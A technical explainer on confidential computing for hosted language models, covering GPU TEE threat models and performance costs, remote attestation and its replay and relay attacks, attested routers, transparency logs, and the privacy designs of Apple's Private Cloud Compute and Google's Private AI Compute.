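- The application may log the prompts itself. If the serving software sends a copy of each one to an error-reporting service, the hardware won't stop it.
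- The serving software may have a bug that lets an attacker in.
- Whoever prepared the virtual machine's software may have made it malicious. NVIDIA has in mind a model provider that supplies this software to run its own closed model.
- An administrator of the attestation or key-release system may be compromised and approve the wrong software.

These limits matter a lot to the clinic because its model is open and its host probably wrote or configured the serving software. The hardware stops the host from reading memory as the machine's operator, but the host could still ship software that saves every prompt. The host leaves the trusted computing base completely only if the clinic can find out which software is running and has some reason to trust that software.

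NVIDIA's documents differ slightly on physical attacks. According to the threat model, confidential computing doesn't protect against them. Nertney and Mandakolathur claim that it does protect against basic ones, such as attaching a device that records traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and exclude only sophisticated ones. The threat model also excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing.

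### What the protection costs

Calculations on the GPU itself run at almost full speed. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main work of a language model, at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU and among GPUs, so its size depends on the workload and the serving software.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the best-controlled measurements. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, another vendor, ran each workload on the same server and disks with the protection on and off, and changed nothing else. With well-configured software, a large model lost about 3% of its throughput (tokens produced per second) on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. A small model on one GPU lost more than a third of its throughput with the standard version of SGLang,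 a widely used serving program.

NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of the unprotected level. In the results it published with this claim, the loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%, so a 2% loss is near the low end of that range. All of these measurements used Intel TDX.

| Source | GPUs and serving software | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 2,048, 32 requests at once | 2.8–3.6% |
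| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned SGLang | The same | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B, prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 256, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, patched SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B, prompts of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens, answers of 1,024, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
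| Yin and Wang | B300, vLLM with default scheduling | Four models with 26 to 35 billion parameters | 13–28% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, limited to 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |

Companies that sell confidential computing produced all of these figures. Yin and Wang ran each test once because they had the B300 server for a limited time, so small differences between their results mean little. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main test with MiniMax-M2.7 five times in each mode, but many of their other results also come from single runs.

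Older results for Hopper vary widely. Schambach and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion parameters on an H200 and lost 63% of throughput with one request and 35% with 64 at a time. That test used serving software from early 2025 and very short prompts and answers, so it is a poor guide to a tuned Blackwell server.

### Why small batches and CPU-GPU traffic cost most

A model produces its answer one step at a time, normally adding one token to each request in the batch per step. In each step, the CPU submits a series of instructions to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that one submission took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 with protection, about 12 more. If a step normally takes time T and needs n submissions, and each submission takes an extra δ, then

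share of throughput lost = nδ / (T + nδ)

They tested this on a model with 9 billion parameters and a batch of eight requests. Without protection, a step took 4.51 milliseconds and needed about 185 submissions. Protection therefore added about 2.3 milliseconds, which cut throughput by a third. A larger batch makes each step longer but needs about the same number of submissions, so it loses a smaller share of throughput. Serving software can also reduce the loss by recording a sequence of instructions and submitting it all at once. When Asad and Grunseid did this for an entire step in a simplified test program, protection made the step 4% longer, compared with 141% when they submitted each instruction separately.

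Serving software normally copies the results of one step back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next. In confidential mode, it has to wait for each copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. This caused most of the loss with standard SGLang, and moving the wait to a separate thread largely removed it. Yin and Wang found a similar problem with vLLM, another serving program, whose default scheduling tries to overlap copying and computing. With protection on, a 27-billion-parameter model produced 21% fewer tokens per second than without it. Turning off that scheduling feature reduced the loss to 9%.

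The two teams disagree about which operations are slow. Yin and Wang attribute nearly all of the slowdown they analysed to small copies from the CPU to the GPU, which took 44 times as long as normal. They found no sign that submitting instructions caused it. Their GPU and version of vLLM were different from the other team's, which might explain the disagreement. Either way, the slowdown comes from many small exchanges between CPU and GPU, and software can avoid much of it.

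The encrypted link slows large transfers. On the B300, data moved from CPU to GPU at 11 gigabytes per second instead of 55. This matters little while the model and its working data stay on the GPU, but it matters a lot when the host saves the stored results for a long prompt in the CPU's memory and has to bring them back. In Yin and Wang's test, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds, though turning off the overlap feature brought it down to 413. Slow loading would also affect a host that starts extra machines when demand rises. A model with 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds to load with the default software and 8.4 seconds with a loader that Yin and Wang had designed for confidential mode.

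With several GPUs, encryption can slow small batches the least. Encrypting NVLink traffic reduces its speed by roughly 10 to 18%, and larger batches create more of that traffic. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs, the loss in overall speed was too small to measure with up to eight requests at once and rose to about 5% with 64 or more. The loss is greater for short answers than for long ones, because the GPUs exchange the most data while reading the prompt. With 1,024-token prompts and 32 requests at once, it was 14% for 256-token answers and 1% for 2,048-token answers. The clinic's assistant reads long notes and writes short letters, so on several GPUs it might lose closer to 10% than the advertised 2% when the server is busy.

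## Remote attestation, from measurement to encrypted session

Before the clinic sends a patient's note to a confidential virtual machine, it needs to find out, without relying on the host's claims, which software is running there. Remote attestation gives the clinic a report signed by the processor that the clinic can check.

### How a machine measures its software

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same number. A program's hash can therefore identify it, and engineers call this hash the program's measurement.

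A computer starts in stages, and in a measured boot each stage hashes the next before running it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give the example of permanent firmware that measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. A malicious bootloader can't avoid being measured, because the firmware records its measurement before it runs. Nothing measures the first stage, so clients have to trust whoever made it.

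The machine keeps these measurements in registers that software can't overwrite. Software can only extend a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. In a toy example with two-digit values, H is the remainder after division by 97, and the register starts at 00. Firmware with hash 17 gives 0017, which leaves a remainder of 17. A bootloader with hash 42 then gives 1742, which leaves 93. The table continues this chain and repeats it with an altered bootloader whose hash is 43.

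| Component | Hash | Register | Hash with altered bootloader | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Bootloader | 42 | 93 | 43 | 94 |
| Kernel | 58 | 46 | 58 | 49 |
| Serving software | 25 | 66 | 25 | 75 |

The last two components are the same in both chains, but the register ends at 75 instead of 66. In this toy version, an attacker could hide the change by also swapping in serving software with hash 16, since 4916 leaves a remainder of 66. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a program.

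Intel TDX has several of these values. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS studied TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs on Google's cloud. The paper describes one value for the TDX module, one for the virtual machine's initial contents, and four registers that software can extend during and after startup.

### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

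Birkholz and colleagues wrote their architecture, known as RATS, for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The architecture names the parties in an attestation. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, a signed set of measurements and settings. The verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party uses that judgement to decide whether to send its data. For the clinic, the relying party is its own program.

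One party must give the verifier reference values, which are the measurements of approved software. Another party, the endorser, must confirm that the key that signed the evidence belongs to a genuine chip. The endorser is usually the chip maker. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport pattern, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result, and shows this result to any client that requests it. In the background-check pattern, the machine sends its evidence to the client, which forwards it to the verifier to check.

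Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, which documents a hosting service the model provider sells, describes both patterns. Customers run a Cohere proxy program on their own machines. If the service runs on AMD processors, the proxy sends a random challenge, receives the raw evidence and checks most of it itself, but uses NVIDIA's attestation service to check the GPU. If the service runs on Intel processors, the machine gets a signed token from Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, and the proxy checks the token.

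A passport is simpler for the client, which only has to read one kind of result and check one verifier's signature. But the result is older each time the machine reuses it. Cohere limits this by making its tokens expire after a few minutes. With a background check, the client can request new evidence in response to its own challenge, but either it or its verifier has to understand each chip maker's format. The client may also see details such as firmware versions, which Birkholz and colleagues warn could help an attacker choose a target.

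### The clinic's exchange, step by step

Suppose the host uses Intel TDX and an NVIDIA GPU, and the clinic runs the verifier on its own server. The exchange could then go like this:

1. The clinic's program picks a long random number n, called a nonce, and sends it through the router to the host's confidential virtual machine.
2. Software in the virtual machine makes a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key, pk, to encrypt a message. Only the private key can decrypt it, and this key stays in protected memory.
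3. The software calculates H(pk ‖ n) and asks the processor for a report. The processor puts this value next to the measurements, in a field that Intel reserves for the software's own data.
4. Only the same machine can check this report. An Intel program in a separate protected region therefore signs it with the machine's attestation key, which turns it into a quote that outsiders can check. A chain of certificates connects the attestation key to Intel.
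5. The virtual machine passes n to the GPU, which signs a report of its own firmware and settings.
6. The virtual machine sends pk, the quote, the GPU's report and the certificates to the clinic, and the clinic's verifier checks them.
7. If every check passes, the clinic encrypts the prompt with pk. The router carries only encrypted text. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and encrypts the answer with a key that only it and the clinic can derive from the exchange.

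The table shows what an attacker could do if the clinic left out one check and made all the others.

| Check | Attack that succeeds without it |
|---|---|
| Signatures and certificate chains | The host writes a false report on an ordinary server |
| Certificates not revoked | Someone with a stolen attestation key signs false reports after the chip maker has cancelled the key |
| Firmware version | The host runs old firmware and exploits a flaw that the chip maker has since fixed |
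| Debugging turned off | The host starts the approved software in debug mode and reads its memory |
| Measurements match the reference values | The host starts a changed version of the software that saves every prompt |
| Nonce is the one the clinic sent | Replay: the attacker presents an old report together with a key stolen earlier |
| Report contains the hash of pk | Relay: the attacker presents another machine's report together with its own key |
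| GPU in confidential mode | The approved software sends the note to an unprotected GPU, where the host can read it |

The debug setting is easy to overlook because everything else about the machine can be genuine. Intel warns customers never to trust a debuggable TEE with secrets. The measurement check works only if the clinic gets the expected value from a trustworthy source, since a host that supplied the value could choose one that matches its own software.

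Revocation checks also need protection against replay. To check whether a certificate has been revoked, the verifier queries a service that acts for the issuer. An attacker could intercept the query and return a response from before the revocation. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which describes the results of its GPU checks, therefore includes a result for whether the response contains the nonce from the verifier's query.

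### Replay, relay and the wrong machine

Suppose an attacker stole the private key from an approved virtual machine and saved that machine's report. Without a nonce, he could use both on an ordinary server for as long as clients accepted the report. The nonce stops this because the old report doesn't contain the clinic's new number. He would need an approved machine to request a new report for the stolen key, and software that makes a new key for every nonce won't do that.

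A nonce doesn't stop a malicious router from relaying messages between the clinic and a genuine machine. The router could forward the clinic's nonce to the machine, get back a genuine, fresh report, and give it to the clinic along with the router's own public key. If the clinic didn't check that the report contained the hash of that key, it would encrypt the patient's note to the router. The router could read the note, encrypt it again for the genuine machine, and return the correct answer, so the clinic would have no reason to suspect anything. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*.

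Security also depends on how long the server uses the attested key. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) put the evidence for a server's key inside its TLS certificate, so that existing TLS software needed few changes. Some later designs attest a long-term key. Gu, Chen and colleagues point out that someone who steals such a key can impersonate the service from an ordinary server. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this, because the thief can forward it to the genuine machine, which will sign a new report for the same key. Their system, TLSLatch, attests the temporary key that a server makes for each TLS connection and holds back the client's data until the check passes.

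Even with all these checks, the clinic may reach a different machine from the one it expected. Two machines running identical software have the same measurements, and each can prove that it holds its own key. An attacker who controls the network can steer the clinic to either one. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), this is dangerous if the other machine is somewhere an attacker could physically tamper with it. The paper proposes further evidence of which organisation the machine belongs to. Birkholz and colleagues mention a simpler option, in which the verifier accepts only the keys of particular machines.

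*PRA-TLS* (2026) addresses a related problem in systems where one protected program receives the client's request and a separate program collects the evidence. An attacker could forward the request for evidence to another machine. To detect this, two protected programs each derive a key from the machine they run on. One encrypts the nonce, and the other can decrypt it only if both are on the same machine.

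### Tying the GPU to the processor

The clinic needs evidence about both the virtual machine and the GPU, including evidence that the virtual machine is using that GPU. Otherwise, the host could present a report from a protected GPU in another server while the virtual machine used an unprotected one.

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues, the GPU signs its report with an attestation key derived from keys built into the chip. According to Schambach and colleagues, a verifier checks the report by reading the versions of the GPU's driver and built-in firmware, downloading NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, and comparing them with the measurements one by one.

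CENSUS found that the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads, but doesn't show that the driver itself is genuine. A malicious driver could weaken the encryption between the virtual machine and the GPU, and the GPU's report would still look normal. The clinic therefore has to check the driver through the virtual machine's measurements.

The virtual machine's software must also check that the report came from the GPU it shares encryption keys with. So the clinic uses the processor's evidence to confirm that the right software is running, and relies on that software to use the right GPU. In RATS terms, the virtual machine is the lead attester, which collects evidence from the other parts of the system and passes it on.

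CENSUS built this link in two stages. Its client first checked a quote containing the nonce and a hash of the server's certificate. The client then used that certificate to connect to the server and received NVIDIA's judgement of the GPU over the same connection. The server chose the GPU's nonce, so the client had to trust the measured software to choose a new one each time. The clinic's exchange avoids this by passing the clinic's own nonce to the GPU.

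A verification service can combine the two checks, which Intel calls composite attestation. Intel Trust Authority checks the TDX quote, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, and includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own token. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, so the clinic could lose access to a machine that is working properly. CENSUS couldn't get composite attestation to work on Google's cloud in April 2025 because of compatibility problems. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) have since drafted a format for combined results on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

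### What a launch measurement leaves out

A nonce shows that the machine signed its report recently, but the launch measurements in it may be weeks old. If an attacker exploits a bug in the serving software on Tuesday, Wednesday's report can contain the same measurements as Monday's, and every check will pass.

Repeated attestation can't show whether an attacker has taken control of a program that was genuine when it started. It can reveal that the host has restarted the machine with different software, or that approved software has since added something to a register. Cohere checks the evidence in every session and says that the result reflects the machine's current state, but its checks have the same limit.

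Measurements also omit anything the software loads later without hashing it, such as a settings file or the model's weights. The clinic can learn which program loaded the model, but it can learn which model was loaded only if that program hashes the weights before using them and includes the hash in the evidence.

### Who runs the verifier

A host that runs the verifier can approve its own machine, so the clinic would again have to trust the host. The clinic could ask for attestation evidence about the verifier, but someone other than the host would have to judge that evidence.

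If Intel runs the verifier, the clinic takes on less additional trust, since it already depends on Intel for the processor. But it must also rely on Intel to run an online service correctly and keep it available. Intel offers customers evidence, signed by its own SGX hardware, that the service ran unmodified code. This evidence would help protect against a dishonest employee or an intruder, but not against Intel itself, because Intel also controls the root of trust for SGX.

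CENSUS points out that Intel can certify attestation keys itself, and advises clients to check the measurements instead of relying only on Intel's verdict. This is good advice, but it can't protect a client from a dishonest Intel, which could certify a false key and use it to sign a report with the measurements the client expects.

The clinic can avoid Intel's verification service by running its own verifier, which downloads certificates, revocation lists and firmware information from Intel. It would still have to trust Intel for accurate information, NVIDIA for the GPU's reference values, and whoever wrote the verifier. On AMD machines, Cohere's proxy does most of the checking on the customer's side, but customers still have to trust the proxy's code or have someone review it.

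### Attested routers and signed records

In the clinic's exchange, the router carries only encrypted text. This arrangement won't work if the router has to read requests, for example to convert them from one provider's format to another's, or if the organisation that runs the model doesn't offer attestation. In either case, the clinic could ask for attestation evidence from the router itself.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents such a router, called AEGIS. The part that handles unencrypted text is an 851-line program inside a TEE. Account management and billing run outside the TEE and never receive the text. A small program on the client's machine checks the signature, debug setting, measurement, nonce and certificate hash, and sends the request only if every check passes. AEGIS then forwards the request unchanged over a new encrypted connection. It can connect only to destinations on a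 list inside the measured program, so the operator can't send the text elsewhere.

The researchers tested AEGIS against altered tool requests, lookalike packages, attacks that wait for a trigger, and credential theft. All four attacks worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds per request. The operator could still see the length and timing of messages.

AEGIS doesn't make the next machine trustworthy. If the clinic used it in front of an ordinary host, that host could still read every note. The paper suggests that AEGIS could require attestation from the next machine, but leaves this for future work. The clinic would then depend on the router's program to check the host properly, against reference values the clinic would also accept.

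The measurement of a router's program doesn't show where the router sent a particular request. Wang and Tian solve this with a contract that the client sends with each request. The contract might require the router to try host A first and allow host B only if A times out. Afterwards, the router's protected program signs a record of each attempt, the reported token counts, the charge, and a hash that covers the whole answer. If the record shows that the router went straight to B, the client rejects it, even though the contract allows B as a fallback. Their prototype completed 30 live requests, each with only one permitted route.

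Signed records can also work without protected hardware. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes that whoever answers a request sign a hash of the request together with a hash of the answer. Models often send their answers in pieces, so AEX links the pieces in a chain:

chain₀ = H(r ‖ e)

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i ‖ pieceᵢ))

Here r is the hash of the client's request and e is the hash of the request after any approved changes (the same as r if there were none). The formulas leave out fixed labels that AEX adds before hashing. They use the same extend operation as before, but on pieces of text instead of software. If someone removes, alters or reorders a piece, the final value no longer matches the signed one.

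AEX also lets routers disclose the changes they make. A router that adds instructions to a prompt can sign a receipt linking the hash of the original request to the hash of the new one, and the client can decide whether to accept receipts from that router. A client can require a signed answer, so a router can't avoid the check by removing the signature. Guan has tested the design with a prototype and simulated services.

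To detect a router's edits, the clinic would have to accept only the host's signature on the answer. If it also accepted the router's signature, the router could change the dose in a referral letter and sign the altered version.

| Mechanism | What the client can establish | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | The router carried the request and answer unchanged, to and from a destination on its list | What the next machine did with the text, and which of the operator's accounts handled the request |
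| Wang and Tian's gateway | The request took a permitted route, the answer arrived complete, and the charge follows the agreed prices | Whether the host counted tokens honestly or ran the model it named |
| AEX | The holder of a trusted key linked this request to this answer | Which weights ran, whether the signer added hidden instructions, and whether the answer is true |

Guan notes that a TEE could sign the AEX records. If software in the host's virtual machine created the signing key and put the key's hash in the attestation evidence, the clinic could link each answer to the software that produced it. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes similar records for public funding agencies that use a model to score applications. For each application, a TEE would sign a record containing hashes of the input, measurements of the model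 and scoring rules, and the evaluation. An unsuccessful applicant could ask an independent auditor to check that the agency had used the declared model and rules, and that nobody had changed the score afterwards. Bicakci acknowledges that the record wouldn't show that the score was fair.

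## Linking a measurement to software that outsiders can inspect

If every check in the clinic's exchange with the host passes, the clinic knows the measurement of the host's software but not what the software does. Even a program that saves every prompt can have a valid report.

The clinic can't recover a program from its hash, so somebody has to produce a program with that hash and somebody has to examine it. If the host does both, the clinic is relying on the host again.

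### From source code to a measurement

The measurement is a hash of binaries, the files that the machine runs. A compiler produces these binaries from source code, which programmers can read. If the host publishes its source code, a reviewer can look for a line that saves prompts, but can't yet tell whether the host built the measured binaries from that code.

Outsiders can check whether a binary came from the published source by compiling the code again and comparing hashes. The hashes often differ even when nobody has tampered with the code, because build tools may write the date, a folder name or the order in which they processed the files into the binary. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone with the same source and tools gets an identical binary and hash. If an intruder had added code on the host's build machine, any outsider who repeated the build would get a different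 hash. The method fails if everyone uses the same tampered compiler, because the hashes would match even though the binary was compromised.

The clinic would need reproducible builds of the kernel, the GPU driver and the serving software. NVIDIA keeps most of its GPU firmware closed, so the clinic would still depend on NVIDIA for that part.

A host that wants to keep its source code private can publish the binary instead. Researchers can then confirm the hash in seconds, but working out what the program does takes much longer. The host could also show the source to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor's statement should include the exact measurement so the clinic can tell which version it covers.

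### How a public log deters secret versions

A host that publishes its software can still make another version for one victim. It could give reviewers a version that doesn't copy notes and give the clinic the reference value of one that does. The clinic's check would pass, and no reviewer would see the version that copies notes.

A transparency log is a public, append-only record of the measurements of approved software. The clinic's program would send notes only to machines whose measurements were in the log. To attack the clinic, the host would then have to list the dishonest version where anyone could find it. The host could still do this, but it couldn't remove the entry afterwards, so the evidence would remain.

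Such logs commonly use a tree of hashes, so that a client doesn't have to download every entry. For a log with four entries a, b, c and d,

root = H( H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d)) )

To prove that b is in the log, the operator sends the client H(a) and H(H(c) ‖ H(d)). The client hashes b, combines it with these values and checks that the result equals the root it already has. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a million entries has about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that the log behind a new root extends the log behind an old one, with no earlier entries changed or removed.

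This works only if the clinic has the same root as everyone else. A dishonest log operator could keep one log for the clinic and another for the public. Clients can detect this by comparing roots, or make it harder by accepting only roots that several independent organisations have signed.

The log offers very little protection if nobody reads it. The clinic's program checks that a measurement is in the log, not whether the software is trustworthy, so it would accept an untrustworthy version as soon as the host listed it. Someone has to notice each new entry, obtain the software and examine it. Even then, a log won't stop a host that needs only a day of access and doesn't mind getting caught later.

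### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple combines these methods in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run. The 2024 post that introduced it, *Private Cloud Compute*, lists five requirements: stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged runtime access, non-targetability and verifiable transparency.

Stateless computation means that PCC uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it after responding. The program that runs the model deletes the data, and the server regularly recycles the memory that handled it. The server's security chip, the Secure Enclave, makes new random encryption keys for the disk at every restart and doesn't save the old ones, so if a bug left part of a prompt on the disk, nobody could read it after the restart.

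The enforceable guarantees requirement means that technical limits should protect the data, rather than staff policy. The user's device encrypts each request for servers it has checked, so the load balancers and gateways in between can't read it. Each server can run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. The Secure Enclave loads the list of permitted code, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running.

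To rule out privileged access, Apple left out the tools administrators normally use to fix servers. PCC has no remote login or debugging tools, so an administrator can't open a session inside it the way a Kubernetes administrator can in an ordinary confidential virtual machine. It also has no general logging system, and only measurements and log entries that Apple specified and reviewed in advance can leave the server.

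### Hiding which user sent a request

Non-targetability requires that an attacker be unable to target a chosen person without attacking the whole system. Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might compromise a few servers, and tries to stop that attacker from steering a particular user's requests to them.

A relay run by another company hides the device's network address from Apple. To show that a request comes from a valid user, the device attaches a single-use credential. Apple signs this credential without seeing it, using a blind signature, so Apple can later confirm that the credential is genuine but can't tell whom it was for. The load balancer then picks a small group of servers without information that identifies the user, and the device encrypts the request only for that group.

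As an illustration, suppose there were 10,000 servers and each request went to a group of 50, chosen uniformly at random. One compromised server could decrypt 1 request in 200. If someone sent ten requests a day, the server could decrypt one about every 20 days. The attacker couldn't choose whose requests to read, but the text of a request might still name a patient.

Apple also tries to prevent compromised servers from entering service. It photographs the components of each server in high detail before sealing it, and checks the server again when it reaches the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues the server a certificate, and user devices won't send data to a server without one.

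### Whether outsiders can check Apple's claims

Verifiable transparency requires that researchers be able to inspect PCC's software and confirm that the same software runs in production. Apple records the measurements of all PCC code in a transparency log, and user devices send data only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Apple also promised to publish the software images within 90 days of listing them in the log or when the relevant software updates come out, whichever is sooner. A version could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders can examine it.

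Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced tools for this work in October 2024. Researchers can check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac in a virtual machine, with some changes to the kernel and the startup process. Apple released source code for some important components, including the one that checks attestation evidence on the user's device. Researchers have to analyse binaries for everything else, so they can't rebuild the whole system from source. Apple offers up to $1 million for an attack that runs arbitrary code remotely, and up to $100,000 for getting a server to run unattested code.

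Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an outside researcher used Apple's virtual machine to find a flaw in the software that prepares PCC servers at startup. The flaw could have undermined the system's privacy guarantees, and Apple paid the researcher $150,000 for reporting it. Attestation alone couldn't have revealed the flaw, because it was in Apple's own approved software.

Apple also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the PCC provisioning system, which prepares and certifies new servers. The examination is useful evidence about the hardware, but it doesn't cover the software that reads prompts.

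Apple remains in the trusted computing base. In the original design, it makes the processors, writes the server software, issues the certificates, and writes the phone software that checks the log. A dishonest Apple could release a phone update that skipped the check. It would risk being caught, because researchers can inspect phone software too, but users still depend on someone noticing the change.

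### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to data centres it doesn't own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company's most demanding features, including complex reasoning and tool use, would run on Google Cloud with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel TDX processors and Google's Titan security chip. According to InfoQ (2026), Apple's own PCC servers keep running alongside Google's.

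Apple counts Google's host software as part of the trusted computing base, even though confidential virtual machines are meant to exclude it. Apple says it doesn't want to rely solely on confidential computing to stop attacks from outside the virtual machine, such as side-channel attacks. It therefore holds the host's software to its rules on public inspection and privileged access as well. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who work for Google, add that the two companies built open-source host software for this purpose.

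The hardware isolation is still there, so if it works, a flaw in the host's software shouldn't expose a prompt. If the isolation fails, the host should at least be running software that outsiders have inspected and that gives administrators no special access. But reviewers have a lot more code to read.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, to guard against tampering in the supply chain. This should make it harder to add an unknown server unnoticed, if something checks each machine against the ledger before it receives data. The announcement doesn't describe how user devices take part in that check.

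Apple requires attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Someone who had extracted one vendor's signing key would still have to forge the other vendor's evidence. If the Titan chip is one of the two, that root belongs to the company operating the machines, so the other root matters more. Two signatures don't help if someone reads data from a genuine machine's memory.

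The extension divides control better than the original design. Google, rather than Apple, runs the data centre, but Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so Google can't change the software on its own.

The promised protections and documentation seem late or incomplete. In June, MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) noted that PCC on Google Cloud was not yet fully implemented. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview and update the PCC Security Guide later in the year. By early December, Apple doesn't appear to have announced that either was complete.

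ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from an automated service that tracks policy documents, dates revisions of the guide to 7 July and 14 August. The August version was still current when the service last captured the guide on 21 October. No heading in ConductAtlas' copy of the July contents list mentions Google Cloud, but this is weak evidence because the chapters might still cover it.

Meanwhile, people are using the service. Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026) reported in November that Apple's most capable cloud model runs on Google Cloud under an extension of PCC's protections. In July, Apple added a popup for features that send data there, according to Christoffel's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026). But users can't learn from the popup which of the promised protections are working.

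### Google's Private AI Compute and other designs

Google's Private AI Compute also extends a phone's AI features to the cloud, but Google does more of the checking itself. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a review that the security company NCC Group did for Google. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it.

The phone encrypts its request with a public key that Google has built into the phone's software. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts data for a server only if the server presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all the tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token only after checking the server's attestation evidence. The phone therefore relies on Google's verifier to have checked Google's software, and never compares a measurement with a public log.

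Anderson and colleagues found several problems, and rated the most notable ones as low risk or hard to exploit. Under particular conditions, timing differences in the relay that hides users' network addresses might reveal who sent a request. Attackers could also exhaust the resources of some components. Google replied that it was fixing the denial-of-service problems, and that traffic from many users already makes the timing attack difficult. The review didn't cover the AMD-based confidential computing platform or the phone apps.

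The reviewers conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue administrator, but not against Google as a whole. Google could make Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server that copied everything. The reviewers call Google's power over the data unavoidable, because whoever designs the AI chips could include a way to extract the data.

This is a good argument about the chips, but issuing a false token is easier, and a different design could prevent it. If phones checked the first server's measurement against a public log, Google would have to list the modified server in the log or forge AMD's evidence. An attack through the hardware would still be possible, but a company would find it harder to hide a feature in its chips than to issue one false token.

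At the time of the review, Google published hashes of the application binaries before using them. A hash lets outsiders see that Google has changed a program, but not what the change does. Google planned to make more binaries available for inspection and to let experts examine the attestation evidence.

| Role | PCC on Apple's servers | PCC on Google Cloud | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
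| Writes the software | Apple | Apple, with host software built jointly with Google | Google |
| Approves each version | Apple | Apple | Google |
| Operates the machines | Apple | Google | Google |
| Makes the main protected hardware | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | AMD and Google |
| What outsiders can inspect | Published binaries and some source code | Open-source host software; Apple has promised all binaries | Hashes of application binaries at the time of the 2025 review |
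| Who has checked it | Independent researchers; an outside examiner, for provisioning | Apple has promised researchers access to live servers | NCC Group, for selected components |

Like Google, Meta both writes the software and runs the service for Private Processing, which supports AI features in WhatsApp. OpenPcc is an open design, so a host could offer a service based on it without having written the software. This would suit the clinic, which could ask someone other than the host to review each version and add it to the log. If the host approved its own versions, the clinic would again depend on outsiders reading the log.

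New features may also weaken statelessness. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a planned server-side memory that would give assistants continuity across a person's devices. If the protection failed, stored memories could expose months of conversations, whereas a server that keeps no data after each request has little for a later intruder to steal. Apple may face a milder version of this problem, because the July contents list in ConductAtlas includes an agent for longer conversations that keeps "bounded cross-request state", meaning some information carries over between requests.

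### Auditors and regulators as relying parties

An auditor or regulator may also need evidence about a model that it can't inspect directly. The model provider doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal its test questions, because the provider could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a TEE that neither side can look into.

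Their method has three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the provider can have a TEE compress it. The TEE signs a record linking the hash of the original weights to the hash of the compressed version.
2. The auditor and regulator agree on the test program and questions. After checking the TEE's attestation, the auditor sends these in encrypted form, and the provider does the same with the weights. The TEE runs the test, outputs one overall result, and signs a record linking it to the hashes of the model, program and questions. This record goes into a transparency log.
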